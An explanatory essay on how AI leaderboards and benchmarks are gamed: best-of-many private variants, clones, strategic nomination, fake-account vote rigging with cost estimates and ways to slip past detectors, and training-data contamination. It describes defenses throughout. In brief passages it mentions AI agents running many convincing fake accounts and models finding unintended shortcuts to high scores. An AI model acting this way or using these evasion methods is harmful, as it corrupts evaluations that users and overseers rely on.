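The two sides disagreed most about how many points a provider gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues gave two figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good models. Each gets a score equal to its true strength plus an error that depends on the voters and prompts it happened to meet. Statisticians call the typical size of this error the standard error. With n votes in evenly matched battles, the standard error of the win rate is 50/√n percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about seven points of score, so

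standard error ≈ 350 / √n points

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.4 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good entries should score about 2.0 standard errors, or 13 points, above its true rating. This excess grows slowly with the number of entries, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Equally good entries | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
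|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's estimate of 11 points for fifty tests is close to the 14 in the table. Ties probably account for some of the difference, because they add less noise than wins and losses do.

Luck can't produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants, because the standard error would have to be 65 points, which corresponds to about 30 votes per variant. A gain that large requires variants whose true strengths are far apart. Arena's main objection to the simulation was that its result depended on a spread of strengths that the researchers had chosen rather than measured on the site.

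The researchers also ran a live test with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each copy. Two identical models measured with that much error will typically score about 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, as Arena pointed out. But a provider that showed only the better copy would still gain about six points on average, which is what the researchers wanted to demonstrate.

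Fresh votes remove a gain that came from luck, because luck in private testing does not carry over to new votes. If Arena discards the votes from private testing, the gain disappears at once. If it keeps 3,000 of them in the total, a 13-point gain shrinks to 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. A temporary gain can still be useful to a developer, because the leader in late November 2026 was only seven points ahead of second place and a new model gets most of its publicity in its first days.

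When the variants really differ in strength, most of the top scorer's lead can be real. Suppose that the true strengths of the 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each variant receives 3,000 votes. The top scorer should then appear about 42 points better than the average variant. About 38 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck, so its lead should shrink by only about 4 points in a fresh round of voting.

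A little live evidence suggests that variants do differ this much. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so it probably isn't all chance, but one pair is weak evidence about variants in general.

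The calculation supports Arena on the narrow question of luck, which adds perhaps 10 or 20 points at first and less over time. It doesn't show whether the real part of the gain is harmless, or whether smaller providers had a fair chance to test in private. Arena argues that helping providers find their best models is good for everyone. That is true if the version voters like best is also the best one for customers, and if the company then releases it. Meta did not release the version that had come second. Outsiders have never seen the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they can't say how much of the 1417 was luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most of a gap of thirty places.

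### Clones as lottery tickets

A provider can also get extra chances at a high rank in public, by releasing several copies of a model and pointing to whichever ranks highest. A second entry of the same or nearly the same model is called a clone. Hays and colleagues compare a clone to an extra lottery ticket, because each copy receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

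Clones also change other models' scores, because they are matched against those models in battles. This could in principle hurt the provider that entered them. Hays and colleagues prove that this side effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. Under those conditions, adding a clone benefits the provider whenever the model has a real chance of finishing first in a ranking the provider cares about and the provider isn't already sure to win it.

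To estimate the benefit, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated artificial votes from them. They then added one to five clones of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest in specialized rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had met fewer than 30 times on average, and much smaller in the main text ranking. Cloning, like vote rigging, works best in the crowded middle of the table. The very best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise.

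These simulated voters behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the simulation had no other source of error. Cloning therefore works even without a mistake in Arena's formula, because votes are limited and providers care about their best result rather than their average.

### Making providers rank their own models

A ban on clones would be hard to enforce, since a provider can change a copy slightly and call it a new model. The remedy that Hays and colleagues propose, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't require anyone to detect clones. Each provider submits a ranking of its own models. The leaderboard calculates scores in the usual way and then applies a cap:

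final score = the lowest among the model's own score and the scores of all models that its provider placed above it

Suppose a provider enters clones A and B, which both have a true strength of 1500, and luck is equally likely to add or subtract 10 points from each. The provider has to name one of them as the better model before it knows which will be lucky, and it names A. There are four equally likely outcomes:

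| Score of A | Score of B | Best score without the cap | B's score after the cap | Best score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 1510 | 1510 | 1510 | 1510 |
| 1510 | 1490 | 1510 | 1490 | 1510 |
| 1490 | 1510 | 1510 | 1490 | 1490 |
| 1490 | 1490 | 1490 | 1490 | 1490 |

The cap lowers the provider's average best score from 1505 to 1500, the same as for a single entry. It changes the best score only in the third row, where B was lucky and A was not. With the cap, the provider's best final score is always that of the model it named first, so entering a second model gives it no advantage.

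In the simulations, the cap reduced the average gain from cloning to about zero. A few models still rose by up to two places because clones change the competition. The cap also brought the whole ranking closer to the true order, since the providers' own rankings added correct information. This advantage disappeared only when those rankings were very inaccurate.

However, a provider may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose it has a closed model with a true strength of 1480 and an open-weight model at 1475, and its only realistic hope is to lead the open-weight ranking. If it honestly puts the closed model first and that model scores only 1465 by chance, the cap lowers the open-weight model's score to 1465 too. The provider would do better to put the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the cap separately within each ranking. This removes the incentive,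 but two models could then appear in one order on the overall table and the opposite order on another.

Providers can also make honest mistakes about which of their models is better, and under the basic rule no number of votes would correct them. A modified version of the rule ignores the provider's ranking once the models' margins of error no longer overlap. Private testing could also help, by letting providers see how their models compare. Hays and colleagues consider such testing harmless as long as the public ranking uses only fresh votes.

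The cap's most serious weakness is that models arrive on a live leaderboard one at a time. A provider could enter A, see it score 1490, then enter an identical copy and rank it above A. The cap never lowers the model a provider ranks first, so the provider could repeat this until a copy scored higher by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work. The cap also works only among entries that the leaderboard's operators know are from the same provider, so a company could evade it by submitting a copy through a partner.

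### Adding a rival's worst opponent

A provider can also benefit from adding clones of other companies' models, a tactic Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination. To move model A above model B, it adds copies of a third model, C, that A beats more convincingly than B does.

The idea comes from the Borda count, the voting rule that Arena's ranking method resembles. Suppose six voters prefer B to A and four prefer A to B. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, B wins by 16 to 14. Then someone nominates C. B's six supporters rank C last, while A's four supporters rank C between A and B. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, A now beats B by 24 to 22, although no voter has changed their preference between them.

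Fleisig and colleagues tested this on their set of 100,000 past Arena votes on 55 models, adding ten copies of whichever model helped the target most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. Combining the method with strategic prompting raised one model by 45 places.

An attacker would struggle to reproduce these numbers. Each copy came with a full set of battles, about 3,600 for the average model in this dataset, so ten copies would typically add about 36,000 battles to the original 100,000. Arena would also have to accept ten entries that behaved identically. Blocking batches of similar models, a defense the researchers mention, should make the attack much harder, though slightly altered copies could still get through.

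A milder version of the effect can occur without an attacker. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by as many as four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced only part of this movement. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models are on the leaderboard.

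As a defense, Fleisig and colleagues borrow a voting rule from Nauru, a Pacific island state, which gives one point for a voter's first choice, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. In the example above, B would beat A by 8 points to 7 before C's nomination and by 7.33 to 7 after it, so adding C would narrow B's lead but not change the winner.

Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers had to adapt this harmonic rule. They first order the models by their head-to-head records, then multiply every win by a weight that depends on the winner's place, r:

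weight = (1 − β) + β / r

The setting β controls how strongly the rule applies. At zero, every win counts fully, as it does now. At 0.75, a win by the first-placed model still counts fully, but a win by the tenth-placed model counts about a third as much.

| β | Largest gain from strategic nomination | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places |
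| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain to 8 places but slightly raises the average gain. It therefore defends against extreme cases, but not against strategic nomination in general. They chose the setting by comparing results on the same data, so it may look better than it would on a new leaderboard.

The reweighting has drawbacks even when nobody is cheating. At 0.75 it reverses the order of roughly 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. It would also make the scores harder to interpret, because readers could no longer convert a score gap into a win rate. If the first-placed and tenth-placed models had each won 50 of their 100 battles against each other, the formula would count the record as 50 wins to about 16. These drawbacks seem large for a problem that a limit on similar entries might mostly solve.

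### Arena's rules as of April 2026

Arena's rules, last updated on April 30, 2026, would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. Arena now lists only models that the public can download, reach through a documented paid interface, or use in a widely available service. It makes an exception for models that launch on Arena shortly before their general release. Their providers must publicly commit to releasing them within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

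The rules also address lucky scores. When a provider has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. Under the plan in Arena's 2025 reply, this applied only to providers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, but the threshold was 2,000 fresh votes, whereas the rules require only "enough". The rules also don't specify whether votes from private testing stay in the final score. Removing them would eliminate the advantage from a lucky score, while keeping them would only reduce it.

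Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It did not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena lets all providers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" and withdraw a variant before its testing is complete. Only the provider sees the results. Readers still can't tell whether a new top-ranked model was the company's only attempt or the best of 27.

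A company can still tune a model for voters as long as that model is public. It could offer a chatty version for people to try and sell businesses a different one under a similar name. It may also choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) for its Arena entry, and the rules don't require customers to get the same one. The rules also don't limit how many similar public models a provider can enter, though Arena may retire older models in a series.

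The written confirmation applies only to early releases, and it relies on the provider's honesty. Outsiders discovered the experimental Maverick because Meta mentioned it in its own materials. If a company lied, Arena would have to notice that the released model wrote differently from the one it had tested. It could perhaps do this with the methods vote riggers use to recognize models from their answers.

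## Fake accounts: identity checks, detection and weighting by record

An attack that needs tens of thousands of prompts is easy to notice if it comes from one account, so a careful attacker spreads it over many. A website can respond by checking who its users are or by watching how they behave. It can also give less influence to accounts without a track record.

### Why fake accounts can't be ruled out

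The standard analysis of Sybil attacks, in which one person or machine presents several identities, is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur considered networks in which computers' only information about each other comes from messages. The messages show identities, such as account names, but not the people or machines behind them. Douceur concluded that a large network can't in practice prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority to match each identity to one person or machine.

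A network without an authority to check identities could make newcomers pass a test that uses up some resource, such as a computing puzzle. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass ten tests at once. If the network tests newcomers one at a time, even a weak attacker can create as many identities as they like, because their computer is free again after each puzzle. To prevent this, the network would have to test everyone at the same time, which is impossible on a website that people join whenever they want.

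Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a site admits anyone recommended by five members, an attacker with five accounts can use them to admit any number of others.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification by a trusted authority is the most commonly cited remedy, but that Douceur didn't explain how the authority should ensure each person gets only one identity. In practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive for a large site. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

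Most websites rely on other companies to check identity, by asking users to log in with an email address, a phone number or a social media account. Douceur warned that such systems can become insecure when those checks change. If an email company makes it easier to open accounts, every site that accepts its addresses becomes easier to flood with fake accounts. Since a site can't rule them out, its realistic aim is to make them cost more than an attacker is willing to pay.

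### What an attack costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give a formula for the cost of rigging votes:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price per account + N × price per action + cost of telling the models apart

N is the number of actions (votes or prompts) the attack needs, and m is the most actions one account can take before the site blocks it.

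The last term is a one-time cost, which the researchers put at no more than $440. To train their classifiers, they collected 50 answers to each of 200 prompts from each model. At the prices AI companies charged, this would cost about $2.20 per prompt for 30 models. An attacker could use fewer prompts, although thousands of copies of the same question would be easy to spot.

In the simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took about 45,000 prompts. The table below shows what that would cost under different defenses if an account costs 50 cents with only an email address and $5 with a verified phone number. Solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, is assumed to cost 0.2 cents through a paid service. These prices and the limit of 50 prompts are illustrative.

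| Defense | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Cost of actions | Total, including $440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | about $0 | $440 |
| Email login, no limit | 1 | $0.50 | about $0 | $440.50 |
| Email login, 50 prompts per account | 900 | $450 | about $0 | $890 |
| Phone login, 50 prompts per account | 900 | $4,500 | about $0 | $4,940 |
| Phone login, 50 prompts per account, CAPTCHA for every prompt | 900 | $4,500 | $90 | $5,030 |

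Requiring a login adds almost nothing to the cost of the attack unless the site also limits what each account can do. With both measures in place, the attack costs about $900 if an email address is enough to open an account, and about $5,000 if the site requires a phone number. Most fans would not spend $5,000, but a company that expects to profit from first place would.

The figures in the table are for a permanent limit, but sites usually limit use per day or per hour. If each account is allowed 50 prompts a day, an attacker needs 900 accounts to finish in one day, 129 to finish in a week and 30 to finish in a month. A daily limit therefore works best against quick attacks, such as one timed to a model's release.

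A stricter limit would also affect honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing it on normal use, for example by setting it at the median. Their data contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each, so such a limit would be very low. A limit at the median would restrict up to half of honest users, including the most active. Arena instead invites unlimited voting.

Identity checks also stop being useful once hiring people costs less than buying accounts. At one prompt a minute and an assumed wage of $5 an hour, the attack would cost $3,750 in wages. If 900 people each worked 50 minutes from their own accounts, they would pass any identity check. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that a site can hardly stop an attacker with enough money to do this.

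They also suggest rejecting or down-weighting prompts that someone has already used. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at $2.20 each. For 45,000 prompts, that comes to $99,000, far more than any other defense in their paper would add. But if the site only checks for repetition among prompts that led to votes, an attacker can repeat a prompt until the target model appears, vote once and move on to another. The attack needs only 696 votes, so the classifiers would cost about $1,500. Fleisig and colleagues' method for recognizing open-weight models needs no training on particular prompts, so it would avoid this cost.

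Requiring logins may also change the ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people might use Arena differently once they are no longer anonymous. Some might leave, and others might stop asking about their health or their employer's business. The new mix of prompts could move models up or down even if every vote were honest. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, so it's hard to say whether requiring them would make the ranking more accurate overall.

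### Spotting unusual voters

A site can also look for accounts whose votes don't resemble those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that works as follows:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely a normal user is to choose each model.
2. Multiply these probabilities together for all the votes an account has cast. The result, L, is the likelihood that a normal user would have voted this way.
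3. Calculate T = −2 ln(L), which is larger for less likely votes.
4. Simulate many normal users, and flag the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large.

For example, suppose normal users choose model M in 30% of its battles, and an account has chosen it ten times out of ten. The chance of a normal user doing this is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so the test flags the account.

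The test is weaker when an account casts only a few votes. A normal user has a 2.7% chance of choosing M three times out of three, which is too high to trigger the test, and a 0.8% chance of choosing it four times out of four, which is low enough to trigger it. An attacker could therefore abandon each account after three votes for M. Casting 696 votes this way would take 232 accounts, which would cost $116 at 50 cents each. Detection is another way to lower m in the cost formula, and the researchers measure its success by how many false votes an account can cast before the test catches it.

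A 1% threshold also flags about one in every hundred honest users, which would be nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data. This is tolerable if the site only ignores their votes, but it would be a poor basis for banning them.

The formula also misses accounts that always vote for a popular model. If normal users choose M in 55% of its battles, choosing it every time is the most likely sequence of votes, so T is as low as it can be and the test never flags the account. The site would also need to count how often each account picks the same model, since choosing M in 100 out of 100 battles would look very suspicious by that measure.

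Attackers can also disguise themselves by voting like normal users in battles that don't include their target. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that their test could identify attackers who voted at random in these battles, because normal users tend to prefer the better model. But when the attackers voted for the model with the higher public ranking, they easily avoided detection.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking instead at the effect of an account's votes. An honest user's votes should help a given model sometimes and hurt it at other times, so an account whose votes always help the same model is suspicious. They also recommend that sites stop people from viewing many battles without voting. This would make it harder for an attacker to vote only when the target model appears, but it would do little to hinder one who knows how to use votes between other models. Fleisig and colleagues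 acknowledge that manipulation remains hard to detect when a group shares the work or when an account votes honestly part of the time.

### Publishing slightly wrong rankings

To catch attackers who copy the public ranking, Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose adding random errors to the scores before publishing them. An attacker who follows the altered ranking will make mistakes that a normal user wouldn't make. The site knows both rankings, so it can calculate

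ratio = probability of the votes under the altered ranking / probability of the votes under the true ranking

A high ratio suggests the account is copying. Suppose that users really prefer A to B 55% of the time, but the site has published scores implying that they prefer B to A 55% of the time. Each vote for B over A multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and each vote for A divides it by the same amount. If an account votes for B 20 times in a row, the ratio reaches 55. A user who judged the answers honestly would vote for A slightly more often than for B, which would keep the ratio low. In practice the site would combine votes from many pairs, because few users see the same pair twice.

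In the experiments, larger errors caught more attackers but also moved the average model more places in the ranking. This damage would be serious at the top of Arena, where the top two models were seven points apart in late November 2026. If Arena added errors with a standard deviation of 10 points to each of their scores, the weaker model would appear to be ahead 31% of the time.

Errors of that size wouldn't catch many attackers either. Voters split almost evenly between two models seven points apart, so a vote for the wrong one is weak evidence of an attack. To expose an attacker quickly, the site would have to reverse the order of models that users can clearly tell apart, and those errors would mislead readers most.

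An attacker could also easily avoid the trap by ignoring the ranking and having an AI model judge the answers in battles without the target. Such a trap would be difficult for Arena to set anyway, because it publishes its ranking software and some of its votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* promises that anyone can use these to audit the leaderboard, and auditors might notice that the published scores were wrong.

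### Fake forecasts and the choice of average

Some fake accounts will get past any detector. On a forecasting site, the damage they do depends partly on how the site combines its users' forecasts.

Suppose 100 accounts forecast the probability of an event. The honest forecasts are spread evenly between 10% and 50%, and every fake account enters 99%.

| Fake accounts out of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
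| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 37% | 32% |
| 40 | 58% | 43% |
| 51 | 65% | 99% |

The median is much harder to move than the mean as long as most accounts are honest. With 40 fake accounts, the mean is higher than any honest forecast, but the median is still within the honest range. Once fake accounts outnumber honest ones, they control the median.

The median has a greater advantage over the mean when people forecast dates. If honest forecasts for the first general AI system were spread evenly from 2027 to 2067, one fake account out of 100 could enter the year 10,000 and move the mean by about 80 years, but the median by only about two and a half months. But 40 fake accounts out of 100 could move the median 13 years later, because the honest forecasts are far apart. The questions on which people disagree most are therefore the easiest to manipulate, even with a median.

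Fake forecasts don't need to be extreme to move the median. In the table's example with 40 fake accounts, entering 45% would move it as far as entering 99%, and some honest users would also forecast 45%. Removing outliers would protect the mean but not the median.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight in its median, which helps an attacker who updates often. If each fake forecast counted twice as much as an honest one, an attacker could control the median with 34 of 100 accounts instead of 51.

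### Giving more weight to a good record

Reputation weighting reduces the influence of accounts that have not yet built a good forecasting record. In the example with 40 fake accounts, giving each of them a tenth of an honest user's weight would lower the median from 43% to 31%. Alongside its median, Metaculus used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records.

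One way to compute such weights is to check forecasts against what happened. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method for sites that recommend films or articles, which would also suit forecasts. Each time someone enters a rating, the system records how much it changed the prediction. When the true answer arrives, the system calculates whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each person's influence so that

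greatest possible harm ≤ total past help + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system is designed to withstand, and c is the maximum total damage allowed from them. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account can add at most 0.01 to the total error. An account that has already reduced the error by 0.30 can add at most 0.31, so its net damage over its lifetime is also at most 0.01.

The method counts only what each account adds. If 100 accounts enter the same good forecast one after another, the first gets most of the credit and the later ones get little, because the prediction has already moved. A system that compares each forecaster with the truth separately would give all 100 accounts a good record. (Payments raise a similar problem, which some scoring rules solve by removing any gain from splitting an account.)

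However, the system also limits honest newcomers, because it can't distinguish them from attackers. Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this level of protection must, in the worst case, discard information from each honest person, in an amount that grows with log(n/c). With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss. That's a modest increase for withstanding a hundred times as many accounts, but a system that could withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone.

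Votes on a leaderboard can't be checked against a true answer. Arena could weight voters only by how much they agree with other voters, which would reduce the influence of people with unusual but sincere preferences, such as experts who notice mistakes that most visitors miss.

### Reputation based on trust between accounts

Another approach is to compute reputations from how much users trust each other. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed one for file-sharing networks, where people had trouble with fake files. Each member divides 100% of their trust among the members who have sent them good files. The system then repeatedly updates everyone's weight:

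new weight of k = (1 − a) × (sum over all members j of j's weight × the share of j's trust that goes to k) + a × starting trust in k

Trust from a highly trusted member counts for more. The operators give starting trust only to a few members they choose, such as the network's designers, and the setting *a* controls how much influence those members have.

The method depends on these chosen members. Suppose honest members mistakenly give 5% of their trust to a group of fake accounts, which give all of theirs to each other. If a is zero, trust flows into the group and never leaves, so the fake accounts eventually hold all the weight. If a is 0.2 and all the chosen members are honest, the fake accounts end up with one-sixth of the weight. Adding more fake accounts doesn't increase this share unless they win more trust from honest members. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the method greatly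 reduced the number of fake downloads even when up to 70% of the network colluded against it.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this dependence on particular members is unavoidable. They call a reputation system symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of links between accounts and treats no account as special. No symmetric system can resist Sybil attacks, because an attacker could, in principle, copy the whole honest network with fake accounts. The system would then have to give the fake copy of the most trusted member the same reputation as the original. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states that such systems are vulnerable even when the attacker can add only one account.

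A system can do better by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as by calculating how much trust could flow through the network's links from a reliable member to each account. No fake account connected only to the attacker can then receive more trust than the attacker does. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that each fake account can still have a small reputation, and the total can grow without limit as the attacker adds more accounts. This would matter a great deal on a voting site, which adds up the influence of all accounts.

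Cheng and Friedman's result, like Douceur's, means that somebody has to decide whom to trust at the start. An AI leaderboard could begin with a group of known experts, but people would reasonably ask who chose them and whether any worked for an AI company. The leaderboard would also need some measure of trust between voters, since visitors to a site like Arena don't rate each other.

### How attackers can get around records

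An attacker can build a good record and misuse it later. Resnick and Sami's limit ensures that such an account does at most slightly more harm than good, but it counts errors on all questions equally. An attacker could gain influence on hundreds of questions that few people read, then use it all on one AI forecast that journalists quote. Records on the most important AI questions are also slow to build. A question about the first general AI system may stay open for years, so a forecaster's influence on it has to come from their record on other topics.

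People can also sell accounts or votes. Resnick and Sami cite Digg, a site that ranked articles by users' votes, where a market developed for high article ratings. Reputation weighting makes an established account more expensive, but it also gives the owner more influence to sell. Identity checks can't prevent these sales, because the account did belong to a real person.

Strict weighting by record would exclude many ordinary users. People in Arena's data cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so most visitors probably never vote often enough to earn a record. If Arena ignored them, its ranking would reflect the tastes of a small group of enthusiasts. But if it gave newcomers full weight, an attacker with a bad record could return under a new name. Loiseau suggests that an entry fee can prevent this, but few people would pay to compare chatbots.

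AI agents probably make all of these defenses weaker. One person could use them to run hundreds of accounts that ask varied questions, judge most answers sensibly and visit at normal hours. Other agents could make reasonable forecasts for months before the attacker needed them. The attacker would still have to pay for accounts, so checks on phone numbers or documents should remain more effective than tests of whether a visitor behaves like a human. Christiano (2016) observed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems were protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes or additional information about users. Arena's ranking method is public and the stakes are high, so it has to rely mainly on additional information about users.

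### What the platforms use

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with Arena, it already had bot protection from Cloudflare, detection of malicious users, and limits on how quickly people could use the site, according to the July 2025 version of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Arena was also adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. An earlier document, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, named Sybil attacks as a concern and described the planned login as optional. An optional login does little to stop fake voters if votes from people who don't log in count just as much.

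Arena's current rules set detailed conditions for companies that enter models but don't mention identity checks for voters. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which reduces random error but does little to prevent rigging. For a model with 1,000 votes from evenly matched battles, about 30 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points.

On prediction markets, identity checks matter little for prices, but they make it easier for investigators to find out who made a trade. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, verifies its customers' identities. Polymarket's original exchange let people trade from cryptocurrency wallets, of which one person can create any number.

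Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing that person's name, for example by scanning their eyes. Neither Arena's rules nor its FAQ mentions using one. Such a scheme could make it much harder to create hundreds of accounts, but by Douceur's argument it would depend on a central authority. It also couldn't stop people from renting out their credentials or voting for a model because someone paid them to.

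## Gaming published tests

Fake accounts can't affect the result of a test with fixed questions, because nobody votes on it. But the questions are often public, so a company can study them and train its model on them. It can also choose which results to announce. The model may also find a shortcut to a high score that the company did not intend.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident. Companies train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post tests, discuss them and copy them from site to site. A company can also add the questions on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyzes this as a way to manipulate a leaderboard. Outsiders can't tell from the score whether the contamination was deliberate.

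*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination can raise scores. A small open-weight model averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science tests after training on 15,000 ordinary examples. It averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of the tests, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples. About 3,700 examples copied from the tests therefore produced more than half the gain from over a million ordinary ones.

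The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long passages that also appear in the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. Test authors can help by adding a canary, a unique string that developers can search for to filter the test out of their training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used tests, including MMLU, don't have one.

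Outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it has seen a test. A model that hasn't should give the published order of the questions no higher probability than any other order. A tester can calculate the probability the model gives to the questions in their published order, then do the same for 99 random orders. The published order would come out highest by luck only 1 time in 100. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and it fails if the training data contained the questions in a different order.

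Another method is to hide part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much more often on questions from existing tests than on newly generated ones.

Such methods can easily miss a test that appeared only once or twice in the training data, so a model that passes these checks may still be contaminated. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that examines a model's internal activity. Given one text the model had seen once and one it had never seen, the detector would correctly identify the seen text 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

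Researchers can also write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible and compare the scores, which avoids the need to look for traces. GSM1k did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about as well on both tests. Writing a matching test is expensive, and if the new questions are harder, even a model that wasn't trained on the old ones will score lower.

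In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported much more obvious contamination. The researchers tested four open-weight base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake.

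The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong. HumanEval, in the table below, is a test of short programming problems.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
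|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Marking leaked questions wrong drops ERNIE from first place to last, but this correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. On GSM8K, where 80.1% of the questions leaked, the correction cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. ERNIE therefore got about 86% of the unleaked questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones, so the leak may have added only about five points to its score. It could have added more if ERNIE had also memorized some of the other questions in a form that the strict matching missed.

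### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix the code of an open-source software project, given a real bug report. A fix passes if it satisfies automatic checks that the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had reviewed. It became one of the standard measures of progress in AI coding, and the best reported score reached 80.9%.

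In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that knew only the descriptions should have had trouble scoring much above 84%.

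The other problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning referred to a feature that the developers had added in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

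OpenAI published examples of memorized tasks, but not the number each model had memorized. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, a rough estimate of how much memorization could have added to GPT-5.2's score. The true figure could be lower, since some of the solutions to those tasks may have been good guesses, or higher, since memorization may also have helped on easier tasks. OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI.

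### Training for the test

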